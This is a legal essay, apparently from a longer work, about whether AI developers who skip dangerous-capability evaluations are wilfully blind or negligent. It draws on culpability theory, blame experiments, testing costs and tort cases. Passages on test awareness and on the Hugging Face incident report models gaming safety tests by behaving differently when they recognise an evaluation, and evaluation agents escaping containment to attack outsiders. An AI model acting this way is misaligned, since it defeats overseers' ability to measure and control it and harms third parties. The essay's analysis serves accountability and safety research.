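In his 1999 article *Contrived Ignorance*, David Luban proposed asking what the person would have done with the knowledge. His worst case is the "fox", who intends to do wrong and arranges his own ignorance only to prepare a defence, and whom Luban considers as culpable as any other wilful wrongdoer. If Larkfield's managers would have released the model whatever the test showed, and cancelled the test only so that they could later deny knowing, they are foxes. If a bad result would have made them delay the release, they are less culpable by Luban's standard, even if they avoided the result for a shabby reason.

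This appealing view punishes people partly for something they never did. Sarch quotes an example from a 2002 article by Kenneth Simons, in which a woman called Deborah goes for a Sunday drive within the speed limit. She is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought it was very dangerous. Simons calls this a bad character trait but says that she isn't driving recklessly. Similarly, a manager's willingness to release a dangerous model doesn't by itself make her guilty if she has no reason to suspect that the model she is releasing is dangerous. Larkfield's managers do have such a reason, so the objection helps them less than it helps Deborah.

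In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), Deborah Hellman, another legal philosopher, argues that whether ignorance is justified depends on whether there were good reasons for it, not on whether those reasons motivated the person. Suppose that Larkfield's cyber evaluation really was too dangerous to run, because the model might have escaped the simulated network, but the managers never thought of that and cancelled the test on their lawyer's advice. Oddly, their ignorance could still be justified on Hellman's view, while a manager who sincerely but wrongly believed that the test was dangerous would not be justified by that belief.

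Sarch accepts that a deliberately ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing wrongdoer only if the ignorance is unjustified, but he doesn't think unjustified ignorance is enough. He gives the example of Patty, who helps her son Charles transport a crate. She decides not to check it for anything illegal because she wants to preserve their relationship, and she would not have helped if she had been certain it held contraband. She has deliberately stayed ignorant, but Sarch doubts that she is as culpable as someone who knowingly transports contraband.

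His alternative depends on a duty to make reasonable inquiries. A person who acts on a strong suspicion is already reckless. Also breaching a duty to investigate makes her more culpable, and a serious enough breach can make her as culpable as someone who knew. Larkfield seems to have a fairly strong duty because it had a near miss to explain, it controls access to the unreleased model, and outsiders would suffer the harm. The managers' motive would then matter much less than how easily they could have run the test. But nobody can say how serious a breach must be to make up the difference between recklessness and knowledge, so a jury would have to guess.

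Gideon Yaffe (2018) thinks knowledge matters because acting with it shows how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. He uses a formal model to argue that failing to inquire can show exactly the same disregard. Suppose, for example, that Larkfield gains $100 million by releasing the model now, and that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm to other people. A manager who releases the model knowing that it is dangerous must value a dollar of their loss at less than 10 cents.

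Suppose that she thinks the model is only 69% likely to be dangerous, and that no test exists. The expected harm is $690 million, so she will release the model if she values a dollar of other people's loss at less than about 14.5 cents. She may therefore care somewhat more about other people than the manager who knows it is dangerous.

A free and perfect test changes this. If she runs it and releases the model only when it passes, Larkfield has a 31% chance of its $100 million, worth $31 million on average. Let w be the weight she puts on a dollar of other people's loss. She does better by her own lights to release the model untested only if:

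100 − 690w > 31, so w < 0.10

Declining the free test shows that she values other people's losses at less than 10 cents on the dollar, exactly as if she had known. Any other probability between zero and one would give the same answer as 69%, because it changes the expected harm and the value of the test by the same proportion.

The result depends on the test being cheap. If running it would cost Larkfield $3 million, the limit rises only to about 10.4 cents, and the manager is still nearly as bad as one who knew. If three weeks' delay would cost $30 million, the limit rises to about 14.3 cents, and skipping the test shows hardly more disregard than ordinary recklessness.

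This approach gives the wrong result when a manager avoids testing for fear of creating evidence. A manager who expects a bad result to cost the company $30 million in lawsuits could count that as a cost of testing, and would then seem less culpable than one who couldn't be bothered to test. The calculation needs a rule about which costs count, and a court would be unlikely to count the cost of being held responsible.

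### How people judge chosen ignorance

Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people think wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) used a game in which one player, the "dictator", made a choice that affected how much money another player received. Before deciding, the dictator could find out the consequences for the other player or choose not to. A third person then saw the choice and the payoffs, and could punish the dictator.

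The third parties punished ignorant dictators less than dictators who had looked first and then chosen the same unfair outcome. But they punished the ignorant ones more when the outcome was fair, so they also disliked the choice to stay ignorant in itself. If jurors think the same way, Larkfield would have something to gain by not testing a model it expects to do harm.

*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) used stories much closer to Larkfield's position. In one, a chief executive called Taylor must decide whether to launch a profitable fertiliser that might kill wildlife. A new study has found that it does. Some participants read that Taylor knew the finding, some that Taylor had never heard of the study, and some that Taylor knew about it but decided not to look at it. In every version, Taylor launches the fertiliser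 and animals die.

In the first experiment, 201 people rated how responsible the executive was on a scale from 0 to 10. The published estimates imply average ratings of about 6.2 for accidental ignorance, 7.9 for chosen ignorance and 9.4 for knowledge. Chosen ignorance was rated roughly midway between the other two, partly because people suspected that the executive who chose not to look had guessed the answer. They rated that executive's belief that harm would follow at about 4.0, compared with 2.4 for accidental ignorance.

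In a second experiment, 395 people were told how likely the ignorant executive thought the harm was, which removed most of the guesswork. The difference in responsibility ratings between chosen and accidental ignorance fell from about 1.7 points to 0.9. Whether the executive put the chance at 20% or 50% made no clear difference. That should worry defence lawyers, because 20% is far from a high probability. However, the participants had no instructions from a judge, and jurors told to look for a high probability might take that difference into account.

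The last experiment tested something like Luban's idea on 194 people. Participants learned whether the executive would have launched the product even after discovering the harm. They rated executives who would have launched it about 1.2 points more responsible on average, and whether the ignorance was chosen or accidental then mattered much less.

Later work suggests that the effort required to find out matters too. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024) ran four studies with stories about people who cause harm without foreseeing it. When learning the truth would have taken a lot of effort, participants were 1.92 times as likely to give a lower responsibility rating as when it would have been easy. They were also more forgiving of people who had wanted to find out but couldn't. Larkfield should therefore get more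 sympathy if it tried to hire testers and failed than if it never tried.

In one of these studies, participants did not rate wilfully ignorant people significantly lower than people who knew. This gives the courts little support, because a study can miss a real difference, and most of the other evidence suggests there is one. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that people blame the wilfully ignorant less than those who know and more than those who are ignorant by accident. The research it covers includes *Why blame the ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen, 2023), which reports two experiments based on *Jewell*. Participants judged wilfully ignorant defendants more antisocial than unsuspecting ones but less so than those who knew. The courts could still be right about culpability, since popular opinion could be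 mistaken, but judges can't claim that equal culpability is simply common sense.

### Two questions for the developer

Two questions help identify a developer's motives for not testing. Would it have run the test if nobody could ever use the result in court? And did it accept the burdens that knowing the result would have brought?

The answer to the first question is no if Larkfield skipped the evaluation because it had no staff, since a guarantee of secrecy would not have produced any testers. It is also no if the managers thought the test too dangerous. If they cancelled it because of the lawyer's warning, the answer is yes, and a prosecutor in a circuit that requires proof of motive has most of what she needs. Simons's objection about the callous driver has less force here, because the imaginary situation is used only to identify the company's actual reason.

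The question also helps with mixed motives, which are probably the usual case. Suppose Larkfield had too few testers and also welcomed the lawyer's warning as an excuse. If it would have skipped the test for lack of staff anyway, the warning didn't change its decision. A court might still hold the warning against the company, because under Kennedy's phrase, wanting a defence need not be the only reason, or even the decisive one.

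However, a "no" to the first question doesn't clear Larkfield. Its managers might have skipped the test because they feared that a bad result would force them to delay the launch under the company's own safety policy. In that case, they would have skipped it even if the result could be kept out of court, but they would still have been avoiding the truth because knowing it could delay the launch.

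If Larkfield had learned that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to add safeguards, restrict who could use the model or postpone the release. A company that takes these steps without testing gains little from its ignorance, so it is hard to accuse it of staying ignorant to avoid them. But Larkfield plans to release the model with the same safeguards as the last one. Whether it skipped the test because of staffing, principle or fear of a lawsuit, it would still benefit from not knowing the result.

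Neither question is an element of wilful blindness in the Ninth Circuit. If Larkfield strongly suspected the danger, deliberately cancelled the test and then added every safeguard that a bad result would have required, a jury there could still find that it knew what the model could do, even though Larkfield had treated the model as a responsible company with that knowledge would have.

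## Tests skipped for lack of money, time or tools

Larkfield's best answer to a charge of wilful blindness is that it would have run the cyber evaluation if it could. A company with no testers has no choice about staying ignorant. Even the *Heredia* majority, which refused to excuse everyone with an innocent motive, accepted that a decision made for "lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate.

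Few companies are unable to test, though. Larkfield could have hired a contractor, moved engineers from another project or launched a month later, so "we couldn't" usually means "it was too expensive". Skipping a test for that reason still fits the avoidance element poorly, because a company that would rather spend its money on something else is not trying to stay ignorant. Janis could have turned off the main road to look at his house but didn't bother, and Posner did not treat that as avoidance. A prosecutor or plaintiff who can't prove avoidance has to rely on recklessness or negligence, where the price of the test matters a good deal.

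### What a test costs

Prices for ordinary benchmarks give a rough idea of what testing costs. The closest comparison is with "agentic" benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, much as it would in a cyberattack. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A single pass through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829 for one leading model. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives similar prices for software engineering benchmarks, from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 per pass.

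Good elicitation takes many attempts. A hundred runs at the GAIA price would cost about $283,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every five hours. A start-up with a dozen staff might have to give up two engineers to pay for them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that rising prices were already straining small academic groups and that the newer agentic benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive.

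Cyber tests can cost even more, because the old tests are too easy for the strongest models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

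One leading AI company dismissed this problem and told him that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. A prosecutor would be more interested in that reply than in the price, because a company that expects its model to discover unknown flaws unaided has come close to admitting that it suspects a dangerous capability.

Time and access are short too. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several teams often share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of attempts before they can test thoroughly. But the developers set those deadlines and caps. If Larkfield gave an outside team four days and the team didn't finish, Larkfield could not use lack of time as an excuse.

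### When the available tests are poor

A developer may have the money to test a model but lack a good test. For biological weapons, the useful measure is how much more a determined person can do with the model than with search engines and other existing tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found few studies that measure this, and criticized the existing ones, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants or lacking proper control groups. A company that skipped such a study might honestly have expected to learn little from it.

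Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the situation was part of a benchmark of behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

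The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's right purpose or a wrong one moved its score substantially, in opposite directions.

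These two experiments measured how models choose to behave, whereas a cyber evaluation measures what they can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network must have the skill to do so, even if it knows it is being tested. Test awareness is therefore a reason to distrust the result only when the model doesn't break in.

### The start-up and the launch date

Two developers might release a model without a full cyber evaluation for different reasons. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank cannot afford a $283,000 test. A company with thousands of staff could easily pay for the test but is short of time only because it chose to promise its investors a launch in May.

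OpenAI has faced this second kind of complaint. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One tester called the change "reckless", according to the same article. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

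The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In a 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan presents this allegation alongside OpenAI's formal answer, in which the company says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed.

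A test can be made shorter without making it worse. The project that spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs cut the time they took from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines. But more machines don't help much with the slower human work of designing attacks, improving the model's tools and reading what the model did. If a company shortened its testing, a jury would want to know which part of the work it cut.

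Complaints continued after the agreements with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research complained on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Security may be a good reason for a developer to limit access, but it is a different reason from a shortage of money or staff.

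Putting a launch date ahead of a test is usually still not wilful blindness, but it does make negligence much easier to prove.

### The manufacturer's duty to test

The leading American case on a manufacturer's duty to test is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a working day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. He had sued eleven manufacturers, six of which remained at the jury's verdict. None of the six had ever tested its products' effects on the workers who used them, although doctors had been describing asbestosis since the 1920s.

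Judge Wisdom held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". The manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its own product, with an amount of research "commensurate with the dangers involved". It can't wait for somebody else to point out a danger. Larkfield could hardly meet this standard by explaining that its evaluation team was small. An expert would have noticed the last model's near miss and arranged for a bigger team or a later launch.

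The verdict was less severe than the judge's language suggests. The jury found four of the six companies negligent and none grossly negligent. It also found that Borel had been careless himself. The $79,436.24 in damages rested on strict liability for failing to warn, which in a case like this depends, as negligence does, on whether the maker could have foreseen the danger. The jury didn't find gross negligence even though the six companies had never tested how their asbestos products affected the people breathing the dust, so a plaintiff can't assume that a missing AI test will prove anything worse than ordinary negligence.

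Rane's 2026 draft, *The Foreseeability Paradox*, points out a difficulty in applying this to AI. People are bad at predicting what a model will do, so whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how carefully the developer studied the model. A developer that studied it less could then claim to have foreseen less. The expert standard in *Borel* partly prevents this, because the court judged what was foreseeable in light of the manufacturer's duty to test.

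Courts also generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Leading developers now run cyber evaluations before release, so a developer that skips them may be departing from such a custom. A shared custom of not testing did not protect the asbestos makers, just as the tugboat owner could not use other tugs' lack of radios as a defense.

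Van der Merwe and colleagues consider three cases plausible grounds for liability, and one is very close to Larkfield's. A company releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals could misuse it or giving it effective safeguards, and someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They assume that he could not have written the worm without the model, and a real plaintiff would have to prove something similar. She would also have to show that the company could have foreseen his crime, and that a proper test would have led to a change that prevented the harm. If hackers stole her money without damaging any property, her claim would be harder still, because negligence law gives only limited protection against purely financial losses.

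### How much testing is reasonable

Learned Hand, the judge in the 1932 tugboat case, offered a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L):

B < P × L

Unlike most precautions, a test prevents nothing by itself, so it is worth paying for only if the result might change what the company does.

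Suppose there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's new model is dangerous, and a 50% chance that a dangerous model causes a $100 million loss. Better safeguards would eliminate the danger and cost $30 million. If Larkfield releases the model without them, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million = $10 million. That is less than the cost of the safeguards, so if no test existed, Larkfield would not be negligent for leaving them out.

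Now suppose that a perfect test exists. In the 20% of cases where the model is dangerous, Larkfield would learn this and pay 30 for the safeguards, avoiding an expected loss of 50. In the other 80% it would change nothing. The test is therefore worth up to:

0.2 × (50 − 30) = 4

Skipping a test that costs 1 is negligent, and skipping one that costs 5 is not.

The answer depends on how good the test is and how strong the suspicion is. The imperfect test in the earlier Larkfield example flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a hundred models each have a 20% chance of being dangerous, it would flag about 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, and miss 4 dangerous ones. Fixing the 24 flagged models at 30 each costs 720, and the 4 misses at 50 each cost 200. The total of 920 comes to 9.2 per model, compared with 10 without the test, so the test saves only 0.8 per model. The next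 table gives the same calculation for the 69% suspicion that Larkfield's head of safety reached.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 69% | 9.3 | 5.6 |

Larkfield could reasonably skip the imperfect test at 20%, even if it cost only 1, but at 69% it should run it even at a cost of 5. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for Larkfield than for a developer that has had no warnings.

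The other, more important change at 69% is that the expected loss from releasing the model as it is has risen to 34.5, more than the 30 that the safeguards cost. On these figures Larkfield should add the safeguards even if it can't test at all, and a test is valuable mainly because it might show that the model is safe without them. A company that says it had too few testers still has to explain why it released the model without adding safeguards.

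No jury will have figures this precise. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard instruction, which gives jurors no formula and asks how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The burden of a test also includes the delay to the launch, and perhaps the loss to people who would have used the model well during that delay, such as security teams looking for flaws in their own networks.

The developer's wealth is not part of the formula. If a test costs 1 and is worth 4, a start-up that can't raise the 1 has a good answer to an allegation of wilful blindness, but it is still negligent if it releases the model untested, because it could have held the model back. Even then, a victim may recover very little from a company with $200,000 in the bank.

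A similar problem arises when no workable test exists. Ramakrishnan describes an argument by Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release the model can itself be negligent. He cites Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 English case that if playing cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, nobody should play it there. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended itself by saying it had no way to make a dangerous model safer. He found no AI company that had tried this defence.

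### When a shortage becomes a pretext

A shortage is not a convincing explanation when the company could easily have fixed it and chose not to. Suppose an engineer tells Larkfield's release manager that the full three-week evaluation is impossible before launch, but that she could run part of it in two days on the simulated network the company already owns. If the manager refuses, lack of time no longer explains the decision. Similarly, a company that got one high quote and gave up has not shown that it couldn't afford a test. One study that Hugging Face describes found that the cost of running identical tasks varied 33-fold, depending largely on the software around the model.

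The company's other spending can also help show whether it skipped a test for lack of money. Developers often publish benchmark scores when they announce new models. If Larkfield paid to run its model through six coding benchmarks for the announcement and then said it had no budget for a cyber test, a jury could reasonably doubt that money was the reason.

Larkfield would find it hardest to explain why it turned down a free test by a competent outsider, because it had already trusted another outsider, a security firm, to use the model early.

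All of this evidence counts for more when the warnings were strong. Companies find money and people for emergencies, so if the security firm's letter changed nothing about Larkfield's staffing or schedule, a jury may conclude that the managers didn't want to know more. A shortage the company created after a warning, for example by moving half the evaluation team to marketing the week after the near miss, counts against it more than a long-standing one.

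A false excuse doesn't by itself prove wilful blindness. Managers may say "we had no staff" because it sounds better than "we didn't want to miss the launch". The jury would have to decide whether they skipped the test to avoid learning the result or only out of greed.

### When releasing the model anyway is reckless

If there is a real shortage of testers, the avoidance element isn't met, but the managers may still be reckless because of what they already suspected. The *Model Penal Code* treats consciously taking a risk as reckless only if doing so grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Larkfield's head of safety, who thinks the model is 69% likely to be dangerous and approves it with the old safeguards, is probably reckless if she knows that better ones would cost less than the harm they would be likely to prevent. The founder of the start-up is not reckless, because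 he never suspected that his model could hack and so was not conscious of any risk.

In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products, Inc.* (1985), the California Court of Appeal held that a jury could reasonably treat the company's decision not to test further as a conscious one, and therefore find that it had consciously disregarded other people's safety, a finding close to recklessness. A woman who used the company's o.b. tampons fell ill with toxic shock syndrome in 1980. The company argued that it could not have consciously disregarded a danger that nobody knew about at the time. But customers had been complaining of infections since 1975, and the company had not investigated whether the tampons were causing them. The federal Centers for Disease Control later needed only three to four weeks to find the link with toxic shock.

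That finding allowed punitive damages, though the trial judge had cut the jury's award from $10 million to $1 million, partly because complaints were few compared with the 70 million tampons sold. Wilful blindness would have been much harder to prove, because the company had no reason to think of toxic shock syndrome and so could not have strongly suspected that its tampons were linked to it. For punitive damages, the jury needed to find only that the company was aware of a more general danger and deliberately decided to do no more tests. The case was also civil, so it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a criminal conviction.

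A prosecutor who can prove only recklessness needs an offence that doesn't require knowledge or intent. Under the Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and recklessly putting people in danger of death or serious injury is a lesser crime. If someone used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, a prosecutor could charge Larkfield with manslaughter without proving that it knew what the model could do. She would still have to prove that releasing the model caused the death, even though a criminal had chosen to attack the hospital.

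Recklessness is less useful to prosecutors when nobody is hurt. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes reckless damage only by someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Larkfield's managers did not access one. A charge of helping the hacker would require that they knew of his crime and intended to assist it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, finds much the same requirements in UK law and proposes new offences for developers, including strict liability for public harm. Under strict liability, Larkfield's shortage of testers would be no defence, whether real or invented.

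## Tests refused on principle

Larkfield's leaders may have had the testers, money and time to run the cyber evaluation and still have thought it wrong to do so. They would find it harder to deny avoidance than a company with no testers, because they considered the test and rejected it. A sincere objection on principle is a good answer to a charge of wilful blindness in courts with a motive requirement, but it isn't enough by itself in the Ninth Circuit, which has no such requirement.

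The reason for refusing a test can also be evidence of what the managers suspected. A manager who refuses because the model might escape has a fairly definite idea of what the test would find, while one who refuses because the test would be illegal may have no idea.

### When the test could hurt outsiders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

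Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July and said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Testers often switch safeguards off to learn what the model can do without them, but this can make a badly contained test more dangerous to outsiders than ordinary use of the same model. A developer that refuses to test for fear of hurting someone can now cite a real case. On Hellman's view, a good reason of this kind might justify the managers' ignorance even if they never thought of it.

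California sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents on 16 November 2026. The state accuses OpenAI of knowing that its models were dangerous and still choosing to test them in an insecure environment with too little supervision. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting with and training new ones. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The state wants a court order, the return of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

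The Attorney General makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and California has yet to prove them. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri added that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

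In its complaint, California blames a test for harm to an outsider, which gives some support to the argument that not testing is safer. But California objects to where and how OpenAI ran the test, and its main criticism would not apply to the same evaluation run on a sealed network with people watching. Skipping the evaluation would also remove only part of the danger, since California criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during training too, and every new model must be trained.

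The complaint is an even weaker reason for releasing a model untested. Larkfield would be refusing to run its model on a simulated network because the model might get out, while preparing to sell it to customers who will connect it to the real internet. Its leaders could answer that customers will get the model with its safeguards on, which is a fair answer if the safeguards are good. But Larkfield designed them for a weaker model, and it could test the new one with them on. If no safe test is possible, the leaders can hold the model back until one is.

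Fear of the test can also count against a developer on the suspicion element. A model that can't break into anything is unlikely to break out of a well-built test network, so managers who seriously expect an escape seem to believe that the model has the ability being tested. But managers might also refuse a test over a 2% chance of an escape that would shut down a hospital, and 2% is far too low for that element. The prosecutor would therefore need to know how likely the managers thought an escape was. Larkfield's head of safety has already put the danger at 69%, so the company can't easily present its refusal as caution about a remote possibility.

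The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Missing a warning is at most negligent, but staff who saw one and chose not to follow it up might have been wilfully blind. California may not have to show which happened under the laws it is using, but a prosecutor charging an offence that requires knowledge would.

### When the result would be hazardous knowledge

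A successful test can produce dangerous information. If Larkfield's model finds an unpublished flaw in real software, the test log will contain working instructions for an attack. The worry is greater with biological weapons, because nobody can fix a disease the way a software company can fix a reported flaw. A developer might reasonably prefer that nobody write such instructions down.

This is seldom a good reason not to test, though it is a good reason to keep the details secret. Larkfield needs to know whether the model can break into a defended network. Its testers could record how many stages of the simulated network the model got through and delete the attack code. They could also use a network whose flaws are already public, so that the model's success would reveal nothing new. Disclosure laws don't force a developer to publish attack instructions either. California's SB 53, for example,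 lets companies redact what they publish to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The distinction between the recipe and the answer helps in assessing the avoidance element. A manager who tells her testers to destroy the exploit code and report only the score is trying to stop a weapon from spreading, and she still learns the fact that matters. If she also refuses to hear the score, concern about spreading hazardous knowledge no longer explains her refusal. The same is true if she turns down an offer from a government body such as AISI to run the test on its own secure computers and send back only a yes or a no.

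Refusing the tests is also harder to defend if Larkfield then releases the model. A determined customer may be able to extract anything dangerous that the testers could have, so the company would be selling a possible source of the knowledge it kept from its own staff.

### When the law forbids the test

Some tests are illegal, or may be. A developer that wants to know whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material can't simply ask the model for it, because a successful test would create the material. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, August 2026) explains that US federal law prohibits knowingly producing, distributing or possessing such material for any purpose, including research and testing. The child pornography statutes apply if the image shows an identifiable child, and a federal obscenity law covers images of children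 who don't exist.

According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, the Seventh Circuit narrowed that obscenity law slightly in August 2026, holding that the Constitution protects possessing AI-generated images at home if they depict no particular child. The ruling does not help developers, because a company's servers are not a home and a test would produce the images as well as store them. The trial judge in the case had refused to extend the protection to production.

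Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a narrow federal law that would protect AI companies from prosecution when they test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, quotes her as saying that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit. Arkansas has exempted this kind of testing from its possession law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers, and Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. As of August 2026, federal law had no such protection.

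The UK has gone further. In November 2025 the Home Office acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing AI for this material, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, according to the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. The power also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Ministers could authorise AI developers as well as charities, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A developer can't rely on the act alone, because ministers must first make regulations and authorise the tester. But once authorisation is available, a developer that never applies will find it hard to blame the law for its ignorance.

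The same act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. A person charged with possession or supply has a defence if he proves that he did not know, "and did not have cause to suspect", what the tool was. Someone with good grounds for suspicion can't use that defence even if he avoided checking, so prosecutors would have little need to prove wilful blindness. The offence targets people who specialise models for abuse, and according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse.

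A legal bar on testing is probably a developer's best answer to the avoidance element, because a company that would commit a crime by testing has no "meaningful choice", in the *Heredia* majority's phrase. But the bar doesn't remove suspicion. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can probably combine them, so a developer may strongly suspect the capability without running an illegal test. In a state such as Delaware, whose definition of knowledge doesn't require avoidance, a developer with that suspicion could be treated as knowing even though the law forbade it to check.

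The law also prohibits only creating and possessing the images, so a developer can lawfully run other tests, such as checking whether its filters reject a written request before the model generates an image. But an engineer at Thorn told Mithani that his team would do more testing itself but doesn't, because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that its own experts do test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

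In July 2026, researchers from MIT and Thorn announced a way to test customised image models without generating illegal images. They feed random data into a model, stop before it produces any image, and measure how the customisation has changed its internal processing. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports that in tests on variants of three types of model, the method identified every one that had been specialised for child abuse images. A website that hosts thousands of customised models could use this method to screen them, and would then find it hard to argue that the law prevented it from checking. The method is of little use yet to the developer of a general-purpose model, because it detects specialisation and the researchers did not show that it works on a base model.

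None of this helps Larkfield. No comparable law stops a company from letting its own model attack a simulated network that the company owns.

### When looking would invade privacy

Privacy is a weak reason to refuse a capability evaluation, because the developer tests its own model on invented tasks and doesn't need anybody's personal data. It becomes a serious reason when the evidence belongs to customers, such as their conversations with a model. Apple is the best-known example of a company choosing not to look at its customers' data.

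In 2021 Apple dropped a plan to detect child sexual abuse images on iCloud after critics objected that the detection would take place on people's own devices. Two plaintiffs using the names "Amy" and "Jessica" later brought a proposed class action, claiming that Apple had failed to limit the spread of such images. Judge Noël Wise dismissed it for good on 14 July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). She accepted Apple's defence under Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. She also said that no existing law requires companies to search for the material, and that it was up to lawmakers to change that. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering their options.

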